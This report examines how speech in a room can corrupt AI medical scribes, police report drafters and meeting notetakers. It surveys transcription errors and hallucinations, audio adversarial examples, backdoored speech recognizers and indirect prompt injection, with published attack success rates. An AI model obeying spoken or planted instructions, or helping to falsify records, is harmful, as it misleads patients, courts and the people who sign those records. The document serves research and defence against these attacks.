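# Ambient speech as an injection channel for AI documentation systems

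## AI-written records and the people who speak into them

An AI documentation system is software that records speech, transcribes it and drafts an official or working record from the transcript. Three kinds are in common use. An ambient scribe records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. A police report drafter uses the audio from an officer's body-worn camera to draft an account of the incident, written as if by the officer. A meeting notetaker joins a call, or runs on a laptop in the room, and writes a summary with a list of tasks. In each case, a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned in existing text, writes the first draft, and a person is responsible for the final version.

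Before AI documentation systems, a doctor, officer or secretary listened and chose what to write down. Now the software can take in everything within range of the microphone, so anyone who speaks in the room supplies part of the model's input. Security researchers use the word "injection" for input that a program wrongly treats as a command. A related worry with ambient speech is that a patient, suspect or colleague might say or play something that changes the record in a way the person responsible for it never intended.

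There is much less evidence about deliberate spoken manipulation of these products than about their ordinary errors. Researchers and users have documented misheard words, invented details and omissions, but few have tried to mislead a working AI scribe or police report drafter through speech. Much of the case for concern rests on tests of related systems or on argument alone.

### How many people use them

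The most reliable figures come from medicine. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a large academic health system that offered an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on January 15, 2025. By March 31, 1,223 of them had used it, and 20.1% of visit notes included ambient scribing. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of US physicians were using AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category includes more than ambient scribes, so it gives only a rough idea of how many physicians use them.

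Hospitals are further along than individual doctors. Duke Health researchers surveyed 43 health systems, and all reported some adoption activity for ambient notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. No other AI application had reached every system in the survey, but "adoption activity" is a loose term that gives little indication of how many clinicians use the tool each day. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) names Abridge, Ambience and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot among the products in use. It also cites a study at five academic medical centers that linked scribes to a modest fall in documentation time and about half an extra visit a week per clinician.

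The best-known police product is Draft One, made by Axon, the company that sells Tasers and body cameras. *AI Writes the Police Report*, by the blogger rawveg, cites Axon as saying that roughly 600 departments have used Draft One to produce 600,000 reports since its launch in April 2024. This is a secondhand vendor figure, and even if accurate, it covers only about one in thirty of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States. Axon (2026) told its shareholders that more than 500 agencies had gone live on Axon Assistant, a body-camera product that officers also use to produce reports. The two counts may overlap heavily. The local news story *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found a "small but growing number" of departments in that state using AI to write reports.

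The figures for meeting notetakers are weaker and measure different things. Software Finder, a software marketplace, reported in 2025 that 19% of workers frequently used an AI tool to generate meeting notes. In a Gallup survey relayed by the data-graphics site Voronoi, 12% of respondents used meeting assistants or transcription tools. In an online poll of 500 employed US adults in July 2026, published by the broadcaster KEYT, 167 people, a third of the sample, said they had been in a meeting with an AI notetaker. The samples differ, but it makes sense that more people have been in a meeting with a notetaker than use one, because one person's notetaker records everybody else on the call.

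### From the microphone to the filed record

The products differ in detail but follow the same steps. A microphone in a phone, camera or computer picks up the sound. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and speaker labelling (diarization) matches the words to the voices. The transcript and a set of fixed instructions then go to the drafting model, the large language model that writes the note, report or summary. The vendor or customer writes these instructions in advance to specify the document's type, headings and style. A signing professional (the clinician, the officer or the owner of the meeting) reviews the draft, makes any necessary changes and files it.

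Some systems merge the early steps by using an audio-language model, which processes sound directly without producing a separate transcript. A reviewer therefore has one fewer intermediate product to check.

In Draft One, for example, the officer selects recordings, enters the incident type, the charge severity and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length, from about 200 words to 600–800, according to Manuals.plus' *Draft One Software*, a copy of the product's manual. The officer can also add spoken narration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in 2025 that the software drafts from the recorded dialogue and ignores the video. It leaves bracketed blanks in the text for the officer to fill in or delete. Finally, the officer signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report.

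The standing instructions can change over time. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a plan for Draft One to learn each agency's preferred terminology and formatting from its officers' recurring edits, so that later drafts use them from the start.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* distinguishes three kinds of police documentation systems. Officers type the facts into the first kind, the second interviews the officer aloud, and the third takes the body-camera recording with no direct involvement from the officer. Only the third lets speech from anyone at the scene into the draft. According to the memo, this kind could save officers the most time but brings additional risks.

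The final human review is stricter in some settings than in others. Most ambient scribe systems require a physician to review and edit the note before it enters the permanent record, according to PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale*, and police officers sign their reports. Meeting summaries often get no such review. Tech.co's *Study* reports that nearly a third of employees admitted to skipping a meeting because they assumed the AI summary would cover it. Those employees can't check the summary against their own memory of the meeting.

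### Who is within range, and what they might want

A body camera cannot limit its recording to the people relevant to an incident. Murphy and O'Brien (2024) report in *Cops are using AI to write reports* that a camera captured "every word and bark" during one search in Oklahoma City. A camera also picks up speech from a nearby television or radio, even when nobody is trying to influence the record.

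People's motives for influencing a record depend on what it is used for. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a police report can influence whether someone is charged, how an insurer assigns liability and how investigators judge an officer accused of misconduct. It also refreshes the officer's memory before testimony, months or years later. A suspect may therefore want an innocent explanation to appear prominently, or an incriminating remark to be left out. After a crash, a driver or a friend who gives a witness statement may want the report to blame the other car. A hostile bystander may just want to spoil the report.

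Police officers can also influence these records by what they say aloud. According to EFF, a deputy chief in Anchorage, whose department found that Draft One saved little time, told a reporter that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", the camera would not pick it up. An officer who understands this can narrate for the draft. Honest narration adds details the draft would otherwise miss, but a self-serving remark made during an arrest enters the transcript in the same way.

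The stakes are more varied in a consulting room, and less has been published about people's motives there. A patient might want a note that supports a prescription, a disability claim or time off work, or one that omits how much they drink. A companion may have separate interests, such as winning a custody dispute or having an elderly relative judged unable to manage money. The clinician has a financial motive because the note helps to justify the bill, and saying aloud that an examination took place puts it in the transcript whether or not it happened.

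In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) predict that meeting participants will start speaking to influence the AI notetaker instead of to persuade the people present, because they may want a certain fact highlighted or their own view recorded as the authoritative one. They don't report how many people do this.

### Five ways speech can alter a record

Most of the people above could also have misled a human note-taker. A useful test of what the software adds is whether a competent human note-taker who heard the same words would have written the same record. If the records would differ, something in the transcription or drafting caused the difference; otherwise, the problem is an old one.

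Accidental background speech is the simplest failure. If a cookery programme is playing while a patient describes breakfast, the draft note might say the patient ate roast duck. A human would have ignored the television. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a case from Utah in which a film playing nearby reportedly led to a draft police report that said the officer had turned into a frog. That was an accident, but if speech from a loudspeaker can enter a record by chance, someone could also try to put it there on purpose.

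An accurately recorded false statement is not an injection. Suppose a patient tells the doctor that he has given up biscuits when he has not. A human note-taker would write that the patient reports having given up biscuits, and a good draft contains the same sentence. Recognition, labelling and drafting have all worked correctly, and the note is a true account of what the patient said. The doctor can still check the claim as before, by asking again or looking at the blood results. A scribe that quietly corrected the patient would be worse, because it would replace his testimony with the software's guess about the truth.

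If an AI-drafted record drops "the patient reports" and states the patient's claim as fact, or attributes the claim to the doctor, it no longer matches what a careful human would have written. A patient who lied is still responsible for the lie, but the software has made it more authoritative than he could have.

A salience cue is ordinary phrasing, placement or repetition that makes a summarizer more likely to include a statement. Evron and Schneier call its deliberate use AI summarization optimization. For example, a colleague might present his wish for a new coffee machine as the meeting's main conclusion and return to it several times, after which the summary lists the coffee machine above the budget. The test gives no clear answer here, because human secretaries also respond to emphasis, and a speaker who clearly marks an important point helps everyone. It would count against the software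 if the same cue changed its summary much more than it would change a sensible person's minutes.

A model may also treat something said in a meeting as an instruction. If somebody remarks that the minutes ought to be in rhyme, the model might write the summary in rhyme, whereas a human would leave the remark out or record it as a joke. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys text or speech in the material it processes as if its operator had given the order. A prompt is the text a model receives to work on, and the injection is "indirect" because the speaker doesn't touch the system's settings and only says something that the model will process. Evron and Schneier, citing other research, write that models cannot reliably distinguish embedded instructions from ordinary content. Their article reports no test of a notetaker on recorded speech, so the claim about these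 products is inferred from how language models behave elsewhere.

Human note-takers follow some spoken instructions. A secretary will remove a remark from the minutes when the chair asks, or record a finding that a doctor dictates, because the secretary knows who is entitled to give such instructions. A documentation system that accepts spoken instructions from the professional must make the same distinction, and it relies on speaker labelling to do so. If the labelling is wrong, the drafting model may receive a patient's words as the doctor's. For spoken instructions, the test must therefore be what a human note-taker would have written knowing who was speaking and what authority they had.

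Computed sound affects the earlier stage, speech recognition. An audio adversarial example is sound calculated to make a speech model transcribe something other than what a person hears. A harmless one might be piano music with a faint hiss, which everyone in the room hears as piano music but the speech model transcribes as "good morning". A human note-taker would hear no greeting and write nothing. Even a flawless drafting model would produce a false record, because it would be working from a false transcript. The categories can also combine, since the planted words could be a lie about the patient's history or an order addressed to the drafting model.

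The test sorts cases by how they happen, not by how much they matter. A faithfully recorded lie about who threw the first punch can help put an innocent person on trial, while a meeting record written in rhyme takes only a few minutes to edit. A mismatch also doesn't prove that anyone interfered. KFF Health News describes an ordinary case in which a scribe's note includes a plan to refer a patient to a neurologist that the doctor may never have mentioned. The finished note alone would not show whether the model invented the referral or someone in the room induced it. To find out, an investigator would need the recording, and perhaps also the transcript and instructions that the drafting model received.

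## How recorded sound becomes a transcript, and how it can be corrupted

In an AI documentation system with separate transcription and drafting steps, the drafting model cannot check a doubtful word against the recording. The unexplained neurology referral in the KFF Health News account could have come from the drafting model, or it could already have been in the transcript.

### From sound to words

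A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a long list of numbers. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer, turns that list into text. DeepSpeech divides each second of sound, which contains 16,000 numbers, into 50 short frames and works out which frequencies are strong in each one. For every frame, a neural network gives a probability to each letter of the alphabet, to the space, and to a blank symbol that means no new letter. DeepSpeech then searches for the most probable phrase, merging repeated letters before deleting the blanks, so that s-s-e-blank-e-e becomes "see".

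Whisper, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI, instead produces the transcript one piece of text at a time (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Muting Whisper*). It chooses each piece based on the sound and the text it has already written, and it stops when the most probable next piece is a special end marker.

A recognizer of this kind combines evidence from the sound with expectations about language. If the sound is clear, it uses those expectations mostly to settle spelling and choose between words that sound alike. It also uses them to guess the words it can't make out when the sound is poor, often producing a fluent sentence with the wrong words in it, which is harder for a reviewer to catch than gibberish.

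Speech from across a room is quieter when it reaches the microphone, and it is mixed with its own echoes, so each frame of audio also contains sound from earlier frames. If a doctor records a visit with a phone on her desk, the transcript may be accurate for her own words but poor for those of the patient's husband sitting by the door. Background noise tends to cover quiet consonants first, including the final "t" that is sometimes the only audible difference between "can't" and "can".

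Overlapping speech is harder to transcribe because two voices reach a single microphone as one combined wave. A recognizer built to produce a single stream of text may transcribe only the louder voice, or join part of one speaker's sentence to part of the other's.

Dialect causes errors even in a quiet room. The network learned its probabilities from training recordings, so a pronunciation that was rare in those recordings gets a low score, and a more common word that sounds similar can score higher. Switching between languages causes related errors. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that real speech in most of the world mixes languages within a single utterance, whereas Whisper starts each transcript with a label for one language.

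### Word error rate

The standard measure of these mistakes is the word error rate, which Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, define as follows:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. A perfect transcript scores zero. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words.

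Suppose a patient says, "I have had no chest pain since the last time I came to see you about my heart in March." If the transcript of this 20-word sentence loses the word "no", that one deletion gives a word error rate of 1/20, or 5%, and the patient now appears to have had chest pain since March. Losing the word "the" would also give 5%, but the meaning would stay the same. Writing "I've" for "I have" is harmless too, but it counts as a substitution plus a deletion, so unless the scorer standardizes contractions first, the error rate is 10%, twice the rate for losing "no".

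The error rate also depends heavily on the recordings. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) lists the share of words that one mid-sized version of Whisper got wrong on three standard collections: 3.5% on LibriSpeech (people reading audiobooks), 6.7% on FLEURS, and 12.5% on VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament). None of these collections consists of consultations or arrests. Huynh and colleagues list rates of 15% to 20% for medical speech, but those systems are several years old and current ones should do better. Even at 5%, a 1,500-word consultation would contain about 75 errors, and the percentage doesn't show whether any of them fell on a "no", a dose or a name.

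The same survey illustrates how much recognizers rely on expectations about language. One older system got 27.3% of words wrong on recordings of Wall Street Journal text when it used sound alone, and 8.2% when it also used a model of which words tend to follow which. These expectations usually help, but they make errors more likely when someone says something unusual, such as a rare drug name or an odd but true detail about a crash.

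### Text that nobody spoke

Word error rate is undefined for silent audio because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript of such a clip is empty, so any text is invented. Researchers call fluent text with no basis in the audio a hallucination.

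In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings made for research on language disorders. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that appeared nowhere in the audio. Of those, 38%, or roughly one in every 260 clips, were explicitly harmful, for instance because they described violence or invented an association between people. The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses or weak voices, the kind a frail patient who takes time to answer would produce.

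Later work has mostly used clips without speech, where invented text is easier to count, and the rates are far higher. Barański and colleagues reported in 2025 that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. Much of it was repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases, applause markers and imitations of animal noises. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.9% for the same model on their own test set, and 72.6% for a smaller version. The results for large-v3 probably differ because the studies used different clips, since the rate varies with the length of the sound.

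Newer recognizers still produce text from audio that contains no speech, though apparently less often. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other systems, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, on files that contained only noise. The systems produced text for between 25% and 36% of the files. The paper's own model, which its developers had trained to detect when the signal was too uncertain to transcribe, produced text for 4.5%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that developers have trained other recognizers on Whisper's output, so those recognizers can pick up its mistakes.

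These rates are for models tested on their own with difficult clips, and a finished product may remove silence before recognition begins. The 1% figure comes from recordings of people talking, so it is probably closer to the rate in a consultation, although speakers with aphasia are not typical patients. A scribe in use has no correct transcript to compare its output with, and *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) found that text-based methods of detecting invented text performed worse without one.

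*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes ordinary non-speech sound as a kind of accidental attack on the recognizer. A person who deliberately left a fan or music running near the microphone might well increase the amount of invented text in the transcript, but they would have almost no control over what it said. This method would therefore suit someone who wanted to spoil a record better than someone who wanted to insert a particular sentence.

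### Which voice said which words

A transcript can have every word right and still be misleading if it doesn't show who said what. Suppose a doctor asks about alcohol, the patient says "no", and his wife says "every night". As plain text this is "any alcohol no every night", and a drafting model could easily misinterpret it as the patient correcting himself. Krčo and colleagues note that converting sound to text discards information about who was speaking. A separate process, speaker labelling, has to restore it.

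Speaker labelling software typically cuts the recording into short stretches and computes a numerical fingerprint of the voice in each. It groups stretches with similar fingerprints, then matches the groups to the timestamped words. The labels are usually "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", so a separate step must identify which one is the doctor.

The conditions that damage recognition also damage this step. Echo and noise blur the fingerprint, and a stretch where two people talk at once may receive only one label. A one-word answer such as "yes" or "no" gives the system very little sound to work with. The system may also give two sisters the same label, or give one man two labels if he starts to shout.

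An audio-language model could in principle avoid all this because its input still contains the voices. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, tested whether such models use them. In a typical case from their voice-assistant benchmark, one person asks the assistant whether to order the new pasta, and a companion cuts in to say that they should have the usual. An assistant that misses the change of voice will treat this as one person changing their mind.

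The researchers used a language model to write interruptions covering 26 kinds of situation, from helpful corrections to irrelevant remarks, and speech synthesis to voice them. The main test has about 2,000 clips with two voices. The model being tested should use an interruption that helps the main speaker and ignore one that doesn't. A companion test, Janus, has another 2,000 clips in which the words look like an interruption but one voice speaks all of them. The researchers kept only clips that Whisper transcribed without error, so misheard words cannot explain the failures.

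Five existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model, followed the prescribed rule on only 19% to 24% of the real interruptions. The rule was the researchers' own and the models had never been trained on it, so a sensible answer could still fail. GPT-4o's answers scored 4.06 out of 5 for helpfulness but met the rule only 21% of the time. Stronger evidence of a problem is that GPT-4o gave almost the same answer whether the same words came in two voices or one, with a similarity of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is identical. For Kimi-Audio the similarity was 0.99. Qwen3-Omni's answers varied more, at 0.39, but it handled interruptions no better.

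To fix the problem, Lee and colleagues trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on thousands of interruptions. Its score on the main test rose from 24% to 82%, but on the Janus test it treated 86% of the single-voice clips as interruptions. It had learned the typical wording of interruptions and was making too little use of the change of voice. Adding ordinary one-person speech to the training reduced the false alarms only to 67%. They fell to 16% when the researchers added counterexamples in which a single voice spoke the words of an interruption, so only the sound could distinguish the two. The final model also did better on 100 real recordings from meetings, a sitcom and the researchers' own sessions, though its score rose only to 60%, from 17% before training.

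Telling the untrained model that several people were in the room raised its score only from 24% to 37%, mainly because it began to ignore the second remark whether or not it mattered. Vendors therefore may not be able to solve the problem by adding a line to the standing instructions. But the benchmark did not test scribes or police report drafters, and the five existing models all date from 2025 or earlier.

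*Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) found a similar preference for words over sound. In one example, a woman on a recording with no car horn asks whether one has just gone off. When asked about the horn afterwards, the model gives the seconds at which it can supposedly be heard. Audio Flamingo 3, an audio-language model, falsely reported absent sounds in response to 1.9% of questions when the false premise was in the typed question, and 53.4% when somebody spoke it in the recording. The figures were 15.6% and 67.1% for absent sounds that the researchers chose to be more misleading. The spoken premises were ordinary speech, with no special signal added. A system that wrote up events as well as words might therefore record a noise because a bystander mentioned it, although nobody has shown this in a documentation product.

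### Sound computed to mislead a recognizer

All the errors so far can happen by accident. An audio adversarial example is deliberate. Let x be a recording and C(x) the transcript that a recognizer produces from it. An adversarial example is a second recording x + δ, where the change δ is smaller than some limit ε, such that

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x).

The limit is meant to keep the two recordings sounding alike to a person. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a phrase t in advance and needs C(x + δ) = t. This is much harder than causing any error at all, but much more useful to someone who wants a particular statement in a record.

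Carlini and Wagner produced the first general targeted results in 2018. They took 100 short recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and made DeepSpeech output the chosen phrase every time. They also altered music so that it was transcribed as speech, and speech so that it produced no transcript. The changed recordings were more than 99.9% similar to the originals. But the method required complete knowledge of the model's parameters and about an hour of computing on a graphics card for each example. It also worked only on files fed directly into the recognizer, and the examples failed when they were played from a loudspeaker and recorded again.

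Other researchers soon got this kind of sound to work when played through the air, within limits. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reported the first success against DeepSpeech, and *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used simulated rooms instead of real ones. *Imperio* (2019) presented examples for the open-source recognizer Kaldi that worked in a real room without any measurements of that room. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) noted that one line of earlier successes used very short phrases, mostly hidden in music, and that another attempt succeeded in at most 3.7% of real playbacks. A survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), lists further physical attacks on recognizers up to 2023, some of which required full knowledge of the model and others none.

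In 2024, Raina and colleagues instead tried to silence Whisper. They computed one burst of sound, less than a second long, for each of eight Whisper models. Adding this burst to the start of a speech recording made the model emit its end marker immediately and transcribe nothing. This worked for more than 97% of test recordings. The same burst worked on speech that had not been used to compute it, so an attacker would not need to know in advance what the speaker would say.

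The attack still required access to each model's parameters, and a burst made for one model was unlikely to work on another. The researchers added the burst to the speech digitally and left background noise and recording conditions to later work, so the 97% does not measure how well a burst played through a loudspeaker in a room would work. The attack failed mostly on longer recordings, and consultations are long. An empty transcript is also about the easiest fault for a signing professional to notice. The experiment did not attempt the more dangerous attack of removing one remark and leaving the rest.

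In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack through the air without access to the target recognizer. They altered speech using a small public version of Whisper as a stand-in, played 100 English utterances from a loudspeaker indoors, and recorded them on smartphones facing it. The word error rate was 7.45% for unaltered speech and 78.23% for altered speech. In a separate listening test, people transcribing the altered clips got only about 5% of words wrong.

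The effect is large and the equipment is realistic, but the test was small, with three speakers and a fixed volume, and its authors call it preliminary. The method garbles a transcript without controlling which words replace the original ones, so an attacker could use it to ruin a record but not to insert a chosen statement. It also alters the speech before anyone hears it, so a patient using it in a consultation would have to play the altered speech from a phone instead of talking.

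Work on audio-language models in 2026 has moved from changing the transcript to changing what the model does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested 13 models and got the behaviour they wanted in 79% to 96% of trials on average. One of those behaviours, directly relevant to records, was reporting that the audio is empty. The attack required the parameters of the model or a closely related one, and the ability to alter an audio file. It partly carried over to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, with success rates from 14% to 98% depending on the agent and the aim.

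Length affected success here too. The success rate on one model fell from 97% to 58% when the recording grew from one minute to ten and the altered passage stayed the same length, though a longer altered passage recovered much of the loss. Chen and colleagues mention online meetings as a possible setting, since each participant supplies part of the audio, but they did not test one, and they left testing on real devices to future work.

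The attack in *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires no knowledge of the model. It mixes hidden or hard-to-follow spoken instructions with a user's own speech. In tests on 11 models that could operate software tools, the models followed the planted instruction 49% of the time on average, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 69% of the time. The added sound also reduced how often the models carried out the user's request, from 76% of cases to 25%. For a documentation system, losing what the legitimate speaker said could matter as much as the planted words.

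Liu and colleagues also played some of these sounds from a loudspeaker up to five metres away, and tested a commercial smartphone. Success generally fell with distance, and they describe the longer-range results as individual cases. Some of their sounds were plain speech in a language the user might not know. These do not fit the strict definition of an adversarial example, because a listener who knew the language would have understood the same words as the model.

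The latest of these papers, *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026), concerns sounds other than speech. It made systems that describe audio report several gunshots in a recording of a man snoring. The researchers also played such sounds through a loudspeaker in a noisy place and recorded them again. They did not test speech recognition and leave open whether the method would work on it. The method would matter for a police drafter only if the product described background sounds as well as dialogue.

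### Why it takes a loudspeaker or an altered file

A person cannot speak an audio adversarial example. The change δ has to take particular values at thousands of moments every second, and no one controls their voice that finely. When a speaker repeats a word, the two recordings differ by far more than δ. Carlini and Wagner could destroy the basic 2018 examples by adding a little random noise. They and others later made sturdier ones, but those were still exact signals that a computer had calculated beforehand. Someone who mumbles, talks over a witness or turns up the radio can cause errors but cannot choose which ones.

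This leaves an attacker with two routes. The first is to play sound from a device within range of the microphone, such as a phone in a pocket or a car stereo. The sound then has to work despite distortion from the loudspeaker and the room, and interference from other people talking. The attacker also usually has to guess which speech recognizer is in use. The second is to alter the audio signal before it reaches the recognizer. A participant in a video call is in a good position to do this because their own computer sends their audio to the meeting, so the altered sound doesn't have to travel through the air. The call software will still compress the signal and may filter it.

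Altering body-camera footage means breaking into the evidence store, and someone who managed that could cut out the inconvenient sentence instead. The advantage of an adversarial change is that the recording still sounds normal, but the true words also remain in it, so anyone who plays it next to the transcript can find the mismatch. None of these experiments used an ambient scribe, a police report drafter or a meeting notetaker.

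An attacker with access to a speech recognizer during its training needs no special sound to corrupt its transcripts. Krčo and colleagues tampered with speech models so that one chosen person's ordinary voice triggered a false transcript. The attack worked on 90% of that person's clips with Whisper and 97% with a recognizer called Parakeet, while almost no one else's speech triggered the false output.

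## When a drafting model treats speech as an instruction

Even if a transcript has every word and speaker right, the drafting model still has to work out what the words are for. Suppose that after a consultation, a trainee is about to present the case to a colleague, and the doctor tells her to leave out the family history. A human note-taker would understand that the doctor meant the presentation, but a drafting model might leave the family history out of the note.

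Nobody in that room was trying to change the record, but a deliberate attempt would rely on the same weakness, which comes from how the model receives its input.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before an ambient scribe drafts a note, the software joins the vendor's standing instructions to the transcript and passes the model the result as one long sequence. The model then writes the note one token at a time, each time computing

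p(next token | standing instructions, transcript, draft so far),

the probability of every possible next token given everything before it. The vendor's instruction to include the family history and the doctor's remark to the trainee are both to the right of the bar. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that both also pass through the same attention mechanism, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token matters. That mechanism has no built-in distinction between an instruction and material to work on.

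Older technologies had a similar problem and solved it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases could likewise run text typed into a web form as a command. The fix was to send the text separately from the command.

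A drafting model receives instructions and transcribed speech through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this makes the comparison with SQL injection misleading. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

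Developers put special markers in the sequence to show where the operator's instructions end and the outside material begins, and they train the model to give the operator's part more authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how the markers affect a model's internal state. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different markers, then trained a small classifier to predict from that state which marker surrounded a passage. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's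 reasoning. Without the markers, the figure was 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, it was 85% again, and the probability that those passages came from the user was 2%. The model was inferring the source mainly from how the text sounded, and the label had little effect.

The confusion also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a private file, the success rate rose from 2% where the internal confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues did not test transcripts of speech. If transcripts behave the same way, a "Patient" label may matter less than whether the sentence sounds like a request to an assistant. Patients often make such requests when they ask their doctors to write something down or leave it out.

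Models do represent instructions somewhat differently from other text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured the statistical distance between the internal representations of instructions and ordinary user text in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The distance, which would be zero if the representations were identical, was about 0.61 at the input and rose to 0.91 by the eighth layer. It then declined towards the output, where the model produces its words. The result is an average over many texts in one model, so it doesn't show which particular sentences a model would follow as instructions.

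Ordinary use is some evidence against the most alarming reading. Consultations are full of commands, such as "breathe in", "take the tablets with food" and "come back in six weeks". Thousands of clinicians use scribes, which would be useless if they couldn't turn these commands into findings and plans. Remarks about the document itself are probably harder to handle, because they resemble the vendor's instructions.

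A related error occurs without an attacker or a command. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes text and types a casual comment below it. Every model sometimes incorporated the comment into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One model turned a remark about a bad night's sleep into part of a technical question.

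A blank line before the comment did not significantly help any model, but explicit markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20. With markers, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 32% to 11.7%. For 17 models, comments got in significantly more often when they suited the pasted text, such as a programmer's note after some code. Panthi and colleagues tested typed text, but they note that dictation carries no record of where pasted material ends. When a doctor dictates a correction and then says something to the nurse, the model must similarly work out where the correction ends, and the remark is likely to be medical too.

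### From hidden text to sound

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual worry was that a user would type something to override an application's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect version, showing that invisible text on a web page could influence the Bing Chat assistant when it read the page. A spoken instruction would usually be harder to hide, because people in the room can hear it.

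Greshake and colleagues also list a threat close to a distorted record, in which a model gives an arbitrarily wrong summary of a document or email.

Five months later, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to pictures and recordings. In one demonstration, an altered audio clip made the chatbot PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy while it discussed the clip. Computing the alteration required full access to the model. The researchers had first tried adding a spoken instruction to a recording, but it did not work. They suggest that it might work on models trained to understand voice commands.

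*Voxtral* (2025) describes an audio-language model that its developers trained to follow both spoken and typed instructions. They converted typed training requests into synthetic speech, including examples in which the model operates other software. A voice assistant needs this training, but in a scribe built on such a model, it might make the model more likely to act on a remark that it should only write down.

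In the first study of prompt injection in medicine, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2024) gave four models scans of nine patients with clearly visible liver lesions. In 297 trials they added an instruction to disregard the lesion, either in the accompanying text or inside an image. GPT-4o missed the lesion in 19% of its answers without an injected instruction and 89% with one, an increase of 70 percentage points. The increase was 18 points for Claude 3 Opus, 35 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36 for Reka Core.

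Claude 3 Opus missed 52% of the lesions without any interference, so these models were already poor at the task. All four are now several generations old, and none of the injections used audio. The study is mainly of historical interest because it showed that a medical setting gave these models no special protection.

### Transcript or direct audio

A text model that reads a transcript and an audio-language model that processes the recording get different evidence about whether a remark is an instruction and who said it.

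| What the model receives | Transcript passed to a text model | Audio-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | Lost, except where the words convey it | Present in the sound |
| Speaker | A text label, which may be wrong | The voice itself, usually without a name or role |
| Punctuation and layout | Whatever the speech recognizer adds | None |
| Words for a reviewer to check | A transcript | Nothing, unless the system produces a transcript separately |

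Tone can help distinguish a joke from a serious request. If a patient laughs and tells the doctor to put him down as 21, the transcript contains the same words as it would if he were serious. An audio-language model also receives the laugh, and could in principle notice that the patient was speaking and not the doctor. In practice it may miss the change of voice, as existing models often did in the interruption tests by Lee and colleagues.

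In a transcript, a speaker label is just more text in the sequence, so even a correct one helps only if the model gives it enough weight.

Some typed injections imitate the markers that divide up a model's input. A speaker can't pronounce a line break or a special marker, and the speech recognizer adds the punctuation. Transcription removes much of the formatting that these injections depend on, but it leaves the plain words of a request intact.

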